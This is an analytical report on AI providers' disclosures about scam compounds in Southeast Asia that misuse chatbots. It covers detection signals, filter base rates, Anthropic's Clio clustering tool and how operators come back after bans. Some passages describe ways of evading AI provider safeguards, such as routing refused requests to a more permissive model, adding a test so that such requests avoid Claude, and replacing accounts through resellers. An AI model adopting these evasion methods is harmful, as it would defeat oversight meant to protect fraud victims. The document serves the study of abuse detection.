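OpenAI can see a scammer type that a target has paid, but it can't check the payment. Reporters could in at least one case, which the Associated Press' *Scams in the US are at a record high* recounts. Simon, an American, lost $800,000 to "Emily", whom he had met online after his wife died. The reporters used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace the money to a compound in Myanmar. They could also show Simon the fake profile and hundreds of pages of his own conversations, which he had thought were encrypted.

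This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the chatbot cases, because it connects a named persona, a real victim, a payment and a place. It doesn't show how much a chatbot contributed to the fraud. That would require matching the compound's files with an AI provider's logs, and no one has published such a comparison.

Reporters interviewed 58 victims, aged 32 to 90, who each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Only one got any money back, from her bank, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026). People who agree to talk to a reporter may have lost more than most, so the range is a poor guide to a typical loss.

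### Missing numbers in the companies' reports

OpenAI rarely publishes the figures readers need to judge how serious a case was. In its account of the Poipet network, OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active, and it said the total losses were unknown. Its October 2025 report on scams has the same gaps.

How long a scam centre uses its accounts matters as much as how many it has. A centre that loses its accounts after two days has had time to translate a few chats, but in six months it could take several groups of targets from the first message to the last payment. OpenAI could publish both the number of accounts and the length of use without identifying a victim. It may worry that these figures would help scammers work out how fast it detects them, but it hasn't given a reason for leaving them out.

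Anthropic has been more specific about the scale of the Telegram bot and the dating apps, but it gave no losses for either.

The scammers' messages, OpenAI's main evidence of harm, can also understate it because the scammers may have discussed some victims elsewhere.

### How targets became victims

Some press coverage made OpenAI's figures sound more certain than they were. OpenAI wrote that the Poipet network "may have interacted with hundreds of targets". Separately, it wrote that users had mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, which it couldn't verify. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* combined the two statements, citing evidence that "hundreds" of victims had lost "thousands of dollars".

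If the network contacted 500 people and 2% of them paid, it had 10 victims, but TechRadar's readers would have assumed at least 200.

Help Net Security and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) both quoted OpenAI's wording and its caveat. But The Hacker News wrongly reported that scammers gave their targets fake screenshots as proof of payment. OpenAI had described scammers who demanded screenshots from the people they told to pay.

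At least one of the stronger claims in news coverage came from an AI company. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that a dating scam, Date Bait, had "likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month", repeating OpenAI's judgement.

### Did OpenAI change the location?

On 3 August, three days after OpenAI published the Poipet case, Help Net Security placed the network in Preah Sihanouk, several hundred kilometres away.

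OpenAI probably changed its text. Help Net Security's sentence about Preah Sihanouk closely resembles the one about Poipet now on OpenAI's page, including the remark that reports have linked the area to scam compounds. Help Net Security and The Hacker News also both refer to crime groups in "East Asia", where OpenAI's page now has "Southeast Asia". One journalist could easily have made a mistake, but two outlets are less likely to have made the same change independently. By 6 August, TechRadar was quoting the current sentence about Poipet.

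OpenAI's page has no correction notice, so this remains an inference. Poipet is the better-supported location, since the network's job adverts were for work there. But an unannounced change would be a problem for anyone who used the original version, such as an aid group trying to locate trafficked workers.

### What the three-to-one estimate counts

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The estimate doesn't measure how much harm the scammers' use causes or how much harm spotting scams prevents.

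Suppose three people paste obvious spam into ChatGPT, and it correctly tells them to ignore it. They would probably have deleted it anyway. Martin's scammer uses it to translate one message that keeps Martin talking until he deposits $60,000. The one bad use did far more harm than the three good ones prevented. The good uses could prevent more harm than the bad one caused if one of the three people was about to send her savings to a fake broker.

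The unit is also unclear, since a text message that goes to 10,000 phones might count as a single use.

The estimate also implies a large amount of abuse. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If that means at least two million, and OpenAI counted both kinds of use in the same way, scammers were using ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month, a figure OpenAI didn't publish itself. The true number would be higher if the ratio was below three to one, which "up to" allows, or if OpenAI missed some of the scammers' requests.

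OpenAI also reported that in every scam operation it described, ChatGPT had helped people identify the scam. This is good evidence that the model can give sound advice about these frauds, but it doesn't show how often the advice came in time or how many victims never asked.

### Which providers have published cases?

In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed recent threat reports from Google and Anthropic. Google's closest equivalent to a compound case seems to be a June 2026 lawsuit. Working with the FBI and American phone companies, Google sued a Chinese scam network that used AI, according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026). Google put the damage in the millions but couldn't give an exact figure. It asked for a court order that would help companies and the police seize the network's domains or freeze its accounts.

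Meta, xAI (which makes Grok) and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to have published any cases in which a compound used their AI models. No provider is known to have published a new compound case from October to early December 2026. A short case inside a longer report, or one in Chinese, would be easy to miss.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed an agreement to strengthen scam prevention and cooperate more closely, according to Texas Public Radio's *The growth of online scams and how to protect yourself* (2026). The agreement won't necessarily produce more public cases, because companies can exchange leads privately.

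A provider's failure to report scammers is poor evidence that they avoid its models. CloudSeven's developers built in Grok, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They included DeepSeek and Qwen even though, according to insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues, their bosses had banned Chinese models. Some providers may have found scammers and not reported them, and others may not have looked.

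Some developers also see less of how their models are used, because anyone can download Llama and many of the Chinese models and run them on their own computers. If a scam business did that, Meta or Alibaba would have no account to ban and no chats to investigate.

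## Which patterns of use gave the operations away?

OpenAI has published nine cases of scam operations that it said were in Cambodia or Myanmar. It has explained what started the investigation in only two, both times a lead from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp.

| Case | Published | What started the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam aimed at golfers | February 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Fake reviews for luxury brands | February 2025 | A tip from Meta |
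| "Wrong Number" task scam | June 2025 | Perhaps a text that reached an OpenAI investigator |
| Fake investment experts | October 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Staged WhatsApp investment groups | October 2025 | Perhaps a text that reached an OpenAI investigator |
| Office in Myanmar | October 2025 | Not disclosed |
| "Date Bait" dating agency | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| "False Witness" law firms | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
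| Four kinds of scam in Poipet | July 2026 | A lead from WhatsApp |

The texts may have prompted OpenAI's investigation of Wrong Number. OpenAI named the operation in honour of "the initial SMS" but never wrote that the SMS came before the investigation. If the texts did come first, OpenAI found at most five of the nine operations from usage alone. It may have found none that way, since it didn't disclose how those five cases began and they could also have started with tips.

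The golf scam is the case most likely to have been discovered from its chatbot use, because OpenAI banned those accounts before Meta investigated. But someone other than Meta could have tipped off OpenAI earlier.

Two scam operations texted investigators at OpenAI, the company whose model they were using. This is less of a coincidence than it may sound, because investigators get scam texts like everyone else, and only the texts that trace back to ChatGPT can become OpenAI cases.

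Outside leads also helped the companies in cases that aren't in the table. An independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot for romance scammers, and OpenAI banned three accounts after the Associated Press shared what its reporters had found.

Meta can see a scammer's WhatsApp account but not his ChatGPT account, so even after a tip from Meta, OpenAI has to work out which of its users are involved. This was probably easier with Wrong Number, because the scammers had written the text with ChatGPT and an investigator could search for its wording. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the accounts, only that it combined evidence from outside its service with what it saw inside.

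### Six signals and their innocent twins

Many requests could be either innocent or abusive, so OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Six patterns stand out in the published cases. OpenAI doesn't say which of them its systems search for and which its investigators noticed only after they had identified the accounts.

One pattern was translation that alternated direction. The Wrong Number users typically had ChatGPT translate an incoming message into Chinese, then translate a Chinese reply into the sender's language. Someone translating a contract works in only one direction, so the alternation suggests a live chat. But Chinese exporters messaging foreign buyers and couples who don't share a language also translate both ways. Translation made up 4.5% of Claude conversations in late 2024, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the blogger Willison.

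Looking at who receives the messages helps distinguish scams from ordinary use. The woman in Chengdu writes to one man, and the exporter writes to dozens of people about pumps. A scam worker may send romantic messages to eleven men in the same week, telling each that she has never felt this way before.

Persona biographies are another sign, although novelists and people who play role-playing games also give a chatbot a character's name, job and hobbies. A scammer pastes in one side of a conversation and asks the chatbot for the other, while a novelist usually invents both. Another difference is that the golf scammers' characters tended to dabble in online investment.

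In the Wrong Number case, the same company names came up in many separate conversations, but the name of any legitimate employer whose staff use ChatGPT would too. A company name is useful mainly because an investigator can look it up and may find earlier accusations, as OpenAI did here.

The same users, apparently working from one country, translated to and from six main languages, including Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Few businesses sell to both Rwanda and Haiti, but a refugee charity might well need all six languages, and a translation agency certainly could.

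Office work can give away an operation too. OpenAI found that Date Bait tracked the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Those names could belong to any telesales firm, but Date Bait also recorded a "kill" value beside each customer's name, which an ordinary firm would not do. Its status reports listed the staff assigned to each victim, and details like these can help an investigator find more accounts.

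Finally, some users called themselves scammers. This is the most direct of the six signs, but OpenAI saw it only in isolated cases, and a user might say it as a joke or to test the model.

Talk about scams is much weaker evidence that a user is a scammer than it seems, because a lot of it comes from people trying to avoid scams. OpenAI's upper estimate is three uses of this kind for every one by a scammer. At that ratio, a filter that recognised every scam message perfectly would still be wrong about the user three times out of four. It would have flagged an OpenAI investigator who, according to the company, pasted in a text from supposed TikTok recruiters and was correctly told it was a scam.

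### Why an accurate filter can be wrong 99% of the time

Scam conversations are probably a tiny share of all conversations, so they are hard to find even with a very good filter. Nobody has published the real share, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is part of a scam, or 100 out of 10 million. A filter with 99% sensitivity flags 99 of those 100. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the almost 10 million innocent conversations. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 flags, or about 1%, are right.

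If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 840 hours. If the provider instead banned every flagged user without checking, it would ban about 100 honest users for every scammer.

Reducing false alarms would improve the filter much more than raising its sensitivity. Catching the one scam conversation it misses would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the wrong flags to about 1,000, and 9% of all flags would be correct. Real filters can perform far worse than this imaginary one. Gressel and colleagues reported a 0% detection rate for romance-baiting.

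A provider can do better by looking at whole accounts and combining several signals. The usual measure of a signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among scammers than among everyone else. The filter's ratio is 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), which isn't enough when innocent conversations outnumber scams by almost 100,000 to one.

Now suppose that 100 out of 10 million accounts belong to scammers, and that an investigator looks for six signals (not necessarily the six above). Every scam account shows all six, and each signal also appears in a tenth of honest accounts, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the signals are independent, meaning that an honest account with one of them is no more likely to have another, the ratios multiply to a million. About ten honest accounts would show all six signals by chance, so the investigator would find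 about 110 accounts, of which 100, or about 91%, belong to scammers.

Real signals are not independent, because one innocent fact can explain several of them. A trading company with customers in six countries will translate in both directions, use many languages, mention the same company name in every chat and ask for help with staff schedules. Suppose the 10 million accounts include 1,000 offices whose ordinary work produces all six signals. The investigator would then have 1,110 accounts to check, and only 9% of them would belong to scammers.

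This also shows why tips are so valuable. If a lead from WhatsApp narrowed the search to ten accounts, one of which was the scammer's, an account that showed two independent signals of the same strength would have about a 92% chance of being the right one. The investigator would need four fewer signals and wouldn't have to search through 10 million accounts.

### From one account to a network

In the example, every scam account showed every signal, but in a compound one worker may translate love messages while another keeps the list of fines. An investigator has to link their accounts to see both activities.

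OpenAI hasn't published what connected the accounts in its Cambodian cases. Its reports on other kinds of abuse, and Anthropic's, give a better idea of how companies build an account cluster:

- **Shared content.** OpenAI found one ChatGPT account that had written articles for two Iranian propaganda operations, which researchers had previously treated as separate.
- **Shared behaviour.** In a cluster of Korean-language accounts that worked on malware, many were active in the same narrow periods, and each handled a different technical job.
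- **Shared technical traces.** Anthropic connected a second group of accounts to a Chinese surveillance operation because both used the same infrastructure.

A scam compound might leave all three kinds of evidence. Suppose one account is used to translate Claire's chats with Martin, and another to produce a daily report that lists "Martin, Ohio, widower". The victim's name connects the two accounts. If both are also active during the same twelve-hour shift and sign in through the same network, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

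Technical traces can also mislead. An account that Anthropic investigated in connection with virus research turned out to be a reseller's relay, which passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Similarly, the tenants of one compound might share an internet connection, which could lead an investigator to mistake them for a single operation. But a single business might look like unrelated users if its workers use different VPN servers.

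A connection between accounts also doesn't prove that all of them broke the rules. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for armed drones, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. In a Chinese case, OpenAI thought several operators might have shared one account, and a single scammer can open several accounts.

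### Reading many chats at once

An investigator who starts from a known account can only find accounts that resemble it. To find kinds of abuse that nobody has thought to look for, Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which analyses large numbers of conversations together. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
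2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It places each conversation with the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. Claude looks at samples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
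4. Claude helps arrange the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings so that a person can browse them.

The "clusters" in the paper are groups of similar conversations, not accounts, so thousands of unrelated people can end up in the same cluster.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

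When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations and removing summaries that contain private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how such summaries might leak private information, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the size limit and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. People review suspicious groups, and as of the 2024 Clio paper, Anthropic didn't automatically ban anyone based on them.

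The best-documented case of abuse found with Clio resembles the problem of detecting scam compounds. In late September 2024, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated spam network. Miles McCain, one of the Clio paper's lead authors, told Platformer in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that asking for keywords for your own blog is fine, but that it becomes abuse when someone does it through a large number of accounts.

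The same method exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and others that used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic says its investigators also used Clio on the report's cases, along with classifiers (automatic filters for harmful requests) and a method that summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. No published report on a scam compound attributes its detection to Clio.

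Clio has helped catch misuse in translation requests, which are scammers' most common use of chatbots. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the company's classifiers sometimes missed forbidden material when a user asked for a translation, and that Clio spotted it. But the paper's example is sexually explicit text, which is recognisable in any language, whereas a scammer's translated question about whether someone has eaten supper contains nothing forbidden.

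The classifiers also produced false positives. They flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, because CVs contain so much personal information. A persona's biography looks a lot like a CV, so a filter tuned to catch such biographies could easily flag job seekers.

### Would Clio find a scam compound?

At the illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one scam conversation, which is too few to show a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

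Investigators can improve their chances of finding scam conversations by narrowing the sample first. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and ran Clio only on those. If Claude picked out translations instead, and every scam conversation was a translation, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 22 scam conversations. That is below the 50-example minimum in a research study, but a safety investigation could still see them.

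If Clio sorts chats by topic, it will group Claire's message about supper with thousands of real ones. It might be more useful to sort chats by whether the user is writing as an invented person to someone who seems to be real.

Questions like this can also produce false alarms. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has almost nothing to base the answer on. If investigators asked what deception each chat contained, Claude might find some in the messages from the woman in Chengdu to her fiancé. The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that the descriptions of groups sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Anthropic's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour.

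Anthropic still uses the tool but has renamed it Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside research groups use the tool to study their own questions, each with about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups saw only the categories and their sizes. When a category suggested misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

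None of the three groups studied fraud. Their data excluded business and API customers, so it would have missed the automated part of an operation like Date Bait. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some API traffic but, according to the 2024 paper, leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts don't allow Anthropic to keep their chats.

OpenAI says it uses its own AI-powered tools in investigations, but it doesn't explain in its scam cases how they work, so it's unclear from those cases whether it has anything like Clio.

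### A lie that no single chat revealed

A reviewer reading one conversation at a time could miss much of what GTG-15001, the Chinese studio behind the dating apps with thousands of AI personas, was doing.

Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. For example, the reviewer might open a chat in which Claude has been told to stay in character as Mia, a 29-year-old nurse in Denver. Mia asks a man about his night shift and tells him about a hike. Companion apps produce chats like this every day for customers who know they are talking to software.

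Reading more chats would make the reviewer more suspicious, because they would show that Mia is one of thousands of personas with the same instructions and the same stages of conversation. But this pattern could also come from an honest companion app, which might have thousands of characters and tell them to stay in character.

To recognise the fraud, an investigator had to compare the chats with the studio's advertising, which falsely promised that users would meet real people. Anthropic also had developer documentation describing features meant to mislead app-store reviewers, which an honest developer would have no reason to build. Anthropic hasn't said which clue it noticed first.

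The studio's traffic was also hard to see as a whole, because it reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway accounts. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these. These checks can close an account for a false registration without anyone reading the chats, so Anthropic may have banned other scammers without learning what they were doing.

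## What happened to the operations after their accounts were banned?

As of early December 2026, no AI provider has published a comparison of a scam operation's activity before and after a ban, such as how many people the scammers messaged in the month before and the month after. The published cases usually end with the ban. In the Poipet case, OpenAI added that it "took steps to make it harder" for the group to regain access, but didn't describe the steps or say whether they worked.

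The companies often write that they "disrupted" an operation, a word that can overstate what happened. In its September 2026 chapter on weapons, Anthropic says this means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, "which shut down the whole operation". But one of these groups, a cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, lost only its known access to Claude. It could keep using the simulation tools it had already built, which don't need Claude.

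### Restarts and excuses

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that large scam centres "very often" respond to a ban by trying to start again with some changes to their behaviour, probably to escape detection. It didn't say how many attempts there were, how many succeeded or how long they took.

OpenAI can recognise a returning group only if its new accounts resemble the old ones. A group whose new accounts were different enough, or that moved to another company's model, would look to OpenAI like a group that had quit.

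One change OpenAI noticed was that scammers who were probably in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, the long dashes that many people now take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI thinks they may have been reacting to bans or just to the online discussion about dashes. Removing the dashes could help fool a target like Martin, but it wouldn't hide anything from OpenAI, which can read the instruction.

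WhatsApp banned the groups in which scammers staged investment chats, and the scammers' targets could see that something had happened. To explain the ban, the scammers began generating messages that claimed a competitor had falsely reported them. One of these messages reached an OpenAI investigator on WhatsApp, so the scammers still had at least one working WhatsApp account after the ban, and apparently still had ChatGPT to write the messages.

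The excuse is clever because a target who already trusts the "investment expert" may take the ban as proof that rivals envy the group's profits. OpenAI doesn't say how many targets believed the excuse.

Claire wouldn't need such a story to explain a ChatGPT ban, because Martin can't see which tools she uses. At most, he would notice that she answered late or that her English was stiff for a day or two.

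### How resellers replace banned accounts

The best published timeline of a banned operator's return comes from a case unrelated to scams. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through partner services that don't retain users' messages.

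That operator was a capable developer with customers to keep, and a scam office on its own might take longer to replace its accounts. But a scam office can buy access from a reseller, who then handles the replacements. According to Anthropic, resellers that serve Chinese AI companies create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

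A large reseller can prepare replacement accounts before a ban. Anthropic describes people affiliated with Alibaba who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the same suppliers were apparently serving several customers at once.

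The studio behind the dating apps with 4,700 invented people also got its access through resellers. Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway accounts and the accounts its employees held directly. It shared its findings with other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded their review. Anthropic doesn't say whether the studio came back or what happened to the apps.

### How much access does a ban take away?

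If each account lasts *L* days and the scammers need *R* days to replace it, repeated bans leave them without access for *R* / (*R* + *L*) of the time.

The examples below are invented, because no provider has published either number for a scam compound. The last column gives the average number of bans during a five-week courtship like Martin's.

| Each account lasts | Replacement takes | Time without access | Bans in five weeks |
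|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2 days | 3% | 0.6 |
| 3 days | 2 days | 40% | 7 |
| 3 days | 1 hour | 1% | 11.5 |
| 60 days | 40 days | 40% | 0.35 |

If accounts last 60 days, a ban barely disrupts the scammers. If the provider bans accounts after three days and the scammers need two days to replace each one, they lose access 40% of the time. But if a reseller can replace an account in an hour, they lose almost no access. The provider would then be banning accounts twenty times as often as in the 60-day case, with less effect on the scammers.

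Slowing the replacement of banned accounts can do as much as detecting them faster, as the last row shows. Anthropic says its systems can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale, and that it bans accounts that fail. This should make each new account harder to get. But scam compounds have an unusual supply of real identity documents, because bosses routinely confiscate workers' passports. No one has published evidence that compounds use these passports to pass an AI company's checks.

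Spare accounts also reduce the time a worker loses to bans, unless the provider bans them all together. Suppose every account is unusable 40% of the time. If the bans come at unrelated times, a worker with two accounts has neither for 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and a worker with five has none for about 1%. If the provider bans all five together, the worker has none for 40% of the time. Providers therefore have a good reason to investigate a whole network before banning it, although the scammers can keep using the accounts in the meantime. Anthropic takes a similar approach to resellers' accounts, which it tries to trace to a particular organisation instead of banning them one by one.

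These percentages all measure access to one chatbot, and scammers can do a lot without it. During a two-day gap, Martin's scammer could use Google Translate, copy old messages or say that Claire had the flu. The gap would matter more if Martin asked a question that the script didn't cover, or if the scammer had forty other conversations to keep up.

### Moving to another model

A scammer can also replace the banned model with another company's. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly saw groups that appeared to use several models. Its examples were propaganda and hacking operations, but some scammers also use more than one. The dating-app studio already used another company's model to suggest replies to its gig workers, so it may not have needed long to replace Claude.

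Software can switch between AI companies automatically. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform for virologists sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, according to Anthropic. The developer also wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Scam software could handle bans the same way, sending messages to another company when one closes an account, without the worker noticing. The scam programs that C4ADS examined already offered several models or translation services, which would make this fairly easy.

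The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is for a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News". OpenAI reported on it in October 2024 and announced a year later that it had banned a new set of its accounts. The original accounts had made unusually heavy use of AI images, while the new ones mostly generated text. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online manipulation, also found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published reports about it.

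This comparison is useful because VIGINUM could observe what the operation posted, whichever model it used. But Stop News continued after the ban. It used ChatGPT to write video scripts and apparently made the videos with other companies' tools. VIGINUM's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the ban from that of the publicity, which might have led the operation to drop images that people had learned to recognise. Such publicity is less of a threat to scam compounds, because they can use a new name and photograph with each target.

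Another propaganda operator that OpenAI banned in 2024 was linked to a campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The operator may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or it may have used both companies' models all along.

Scammers could also avoid bans by running a downloadable (open-weight) model such as Llama themselves. Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban interrupted the consultant's design work but didn't affect the platform.

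No published case shows a compound running its own model. Translation would be one of the easier tasks to move to a local model, which would also address the bosses' fear of Chinese surveillance, because the chats would never leave the building. But somebody would have to buy the computers and keep them working. The bosses have little reason to do that as long as replacement ChatGPT accounts are easy to get, though more effective bans would give them one.

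If the operations did move to another provider, the one that banned them could no longer see what they were doing. A provider can investigate an operation again if it comes back. Anthropic learned more about the virology platform after the operator returned, including that the virus research had probably gone beyond a funding proposal.

### Leads, evidence and lost files

Banning a scammer's chatbot account may disrupt the scam less than the information the provider passes on to other companies. The worker can still reach Martin if OpenAI closes the account he uses to write Claire's messages, but if WhatsApp bans Claire's number, he has to find another way to contact Martin and explain why she has a new number. OpenAI says it and Meta have each shared information about scammers that contributed to further investigation and enforcement, but it doesn't say how many accounts Meta removed as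 a result.

Police can also receive leads, as they apparently did in the Poipet case, though OpenAI mentions no resulting arrest or rescue in any of its published compound cases. Stopping the scam conflicts with investigating it, because a ban warns the group that someone has noticed. Waiting might give the police time to identify the managers, but Martin could lose his $60,000 in the meantime.

The scammers may also lose work they stored in the banned accounts, such as persona biographies, tested prompts and old chats. For most workers this is probably a small loss. Martin's side of the conversation is on WhatsApp, and the script belongs to the boss, who probably has a copy. A group like Date Bait, which had ChatGPT write its daily reports on victims and staff, could lose more if it hadn't saved the reports elsewhere. Users of a program like KT might lose very little, because the program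 stores their notes itself.

### What happened after the raid on KK Park

Raids on compounds give a better picture of how scam businesses recover than account bans do, because outsiders can study satellite images and talk to people who worked there. Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October 2025, detaining 2,198 people and seizing 30 sets of equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to Castanet's *Myanmar military raids major cybercrime center, detains over 2,000 people*.

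The army then began to demolish the compound. Officials said that by 13 December it had demolished 413 buildings and had 222 left to clear. *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reported a much lower count by the Center for Information Resilience, a human rights group in London. The group found that the first wave of demolition, which the government called complete, had flattened 31 buildings and partly damaged at least 78. Satellite images from 4 December showed most of the compound's buildings wholly or partly intact. Demolition after that date could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

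The streets of KK Park looked empty, and an analyst at the anti-trafficking group IJM said nobody could restart there at the same scale. The raid probably closed most of the compound, at least for a time, but many of its businesses seem to have survived.

About 1,500 workers left through official channels in Thailand, out of a workforce estimated in the tens of thousands. A Filipina worker told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff, its computers and its Wi-Fi equipment to a nearby compound called Huanya. It wanted to resume a gold investment scam on older American men as quickly as possible. More than 200 African workers went to another compound, Apollo. About 100 people spent a week at a third compound and then moved on, most reportedly to Cambodia, Mauritius and elsewhere in Africa. Recruiters also advertised on Telegram for displaced workers, and one appeared to offer work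 from home.

This testimony comes from a handful of people, several of them still captive, and can't show what share of the businesses restarted. But it fits the phone data, in which IJM found that some of KK Park's devices were at a new compound by January 2026.

A scam business evidently depends more on its staff, computers and internet connection than on a particular building, so it can move after a raid. Moving requires vehicles, a new landlord and probably some bribes. Replacing a banned chatbot account is much easier, so a ban is unlikely to close a group that can survive a raid.

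Preserving a scam compound's evidence may matter more than destroying its equipment. In November 2025, a rebel group, the Karen National Union, captured a compound called Shunda Park and gave Thai authorities evidence that included 604 phones, bank cards and computers. Myanmar's state television had shown a steamroller crushing scammers' computers. The rebels accused the army of destroying evidence to protect the people in charge, which a state newspaper denied. An AI provider that bans a network has a similar choice between preserving the chats for investigators and letting them expire.

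### What happened after the Starlink cut-off

The Starlink case is the closest physical parallel to a chatbot ban, because an American company cut off individual customers for breaking its rules. Scammers had turned to satellite dishes when Thailand cut off the border areas' internet in February 2025. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that IJM counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds that April, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Thailand's cutoff doesn't explain all of the increase, since investigators had already seen many dishes in the compounds by February.

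The compounds also grew. *Myanmar scam centres using Musk’s Starlink booming despite crackdown* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) describes new buildings going up "at a dizzying pace" within months of that year's first crackdown.

In late October 2025, SpaceX said it had disconnected more than 2,500 devices near suspected scam centres. The effect initially seemed large. The internet registry APNIC estimated that up to 14% of Myanmar's internet users had connected through Starlink that summer, but that the share was below 7% by 10 November, according to Malay Mail's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025).

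The fall began at the end of September, about three weeks before SpaceX's announcement, so the announcement can't explain all of it. The figures also cover the whole country. If Myanmar has 20 million internet users, a fall of seven percentage points is 1.4 million people, or 560 for every device that SpaceX disconnected. It would be hard to connect that many people through one dish, even in a crowded scam office. The estimates may be unreliable, or ordinary users may have lost access or switched for other reasons.

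The Starlink cut-off was patchy inside the compounds. A captive worker told Kinetz that three of his company's four Starlink units had stopped working but the fourth still functioned, so the company was still online. Starlink also still worked at another compound, Deko Park. The Associated Press gave SpaceX the locations of both compounds and got no reply.

By mid-2026, Starlink was again Myanmar's largest internet provider. Scam groups had built at least 25 new compounds deeper inside the country, and devices at 13 or more of them connected through Starlink between early March and the end of May, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). The Starlink cut-off would have looked like a success in November 2025 but a failure six months later, so any study of a chatbot ban would need to follow the scammers for at least six months.

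Scammers in some areas eventually abandoned Starlink. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*, published in August 2026, describes compounds in the hills south of Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border. Scammers there had paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht for each device on the black market, three to ten times the retail price. In July, after more disconnections and a sharp drop in speed, they began switching to fibre-optic cable from Myawaddy. The report relies on local sources, including a resident who said a Starlink connection could now barely support two phones.

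The high prices show that restrictions can make access more expensive, but they weren't high enough to put the compounds out of business. At the top of the range, a device cost roughly $9,000. One Thai survivor told OHCHR that a single worker had to bring in about that much each day. A compound with quotas like that would keep replacing its chatbot accounts unless they became very expensive.

Scams around Myawaddy were still thriving in July 2026, despite another round of demolitions at the Shwe Kokko compound, according to residents and analysts in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. SpaceX could truthfully report fewer scammers on its network in the places that had switched to cable. An AI provider could also truthfully report fewer scammers if its banned users had all moved to a competitor. To find out whether a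 ban reduced fraud, the provider would need help from a company that can see the scammers' messages to their targets, such as Meta, or from investigators who can follow the same people between compounds.

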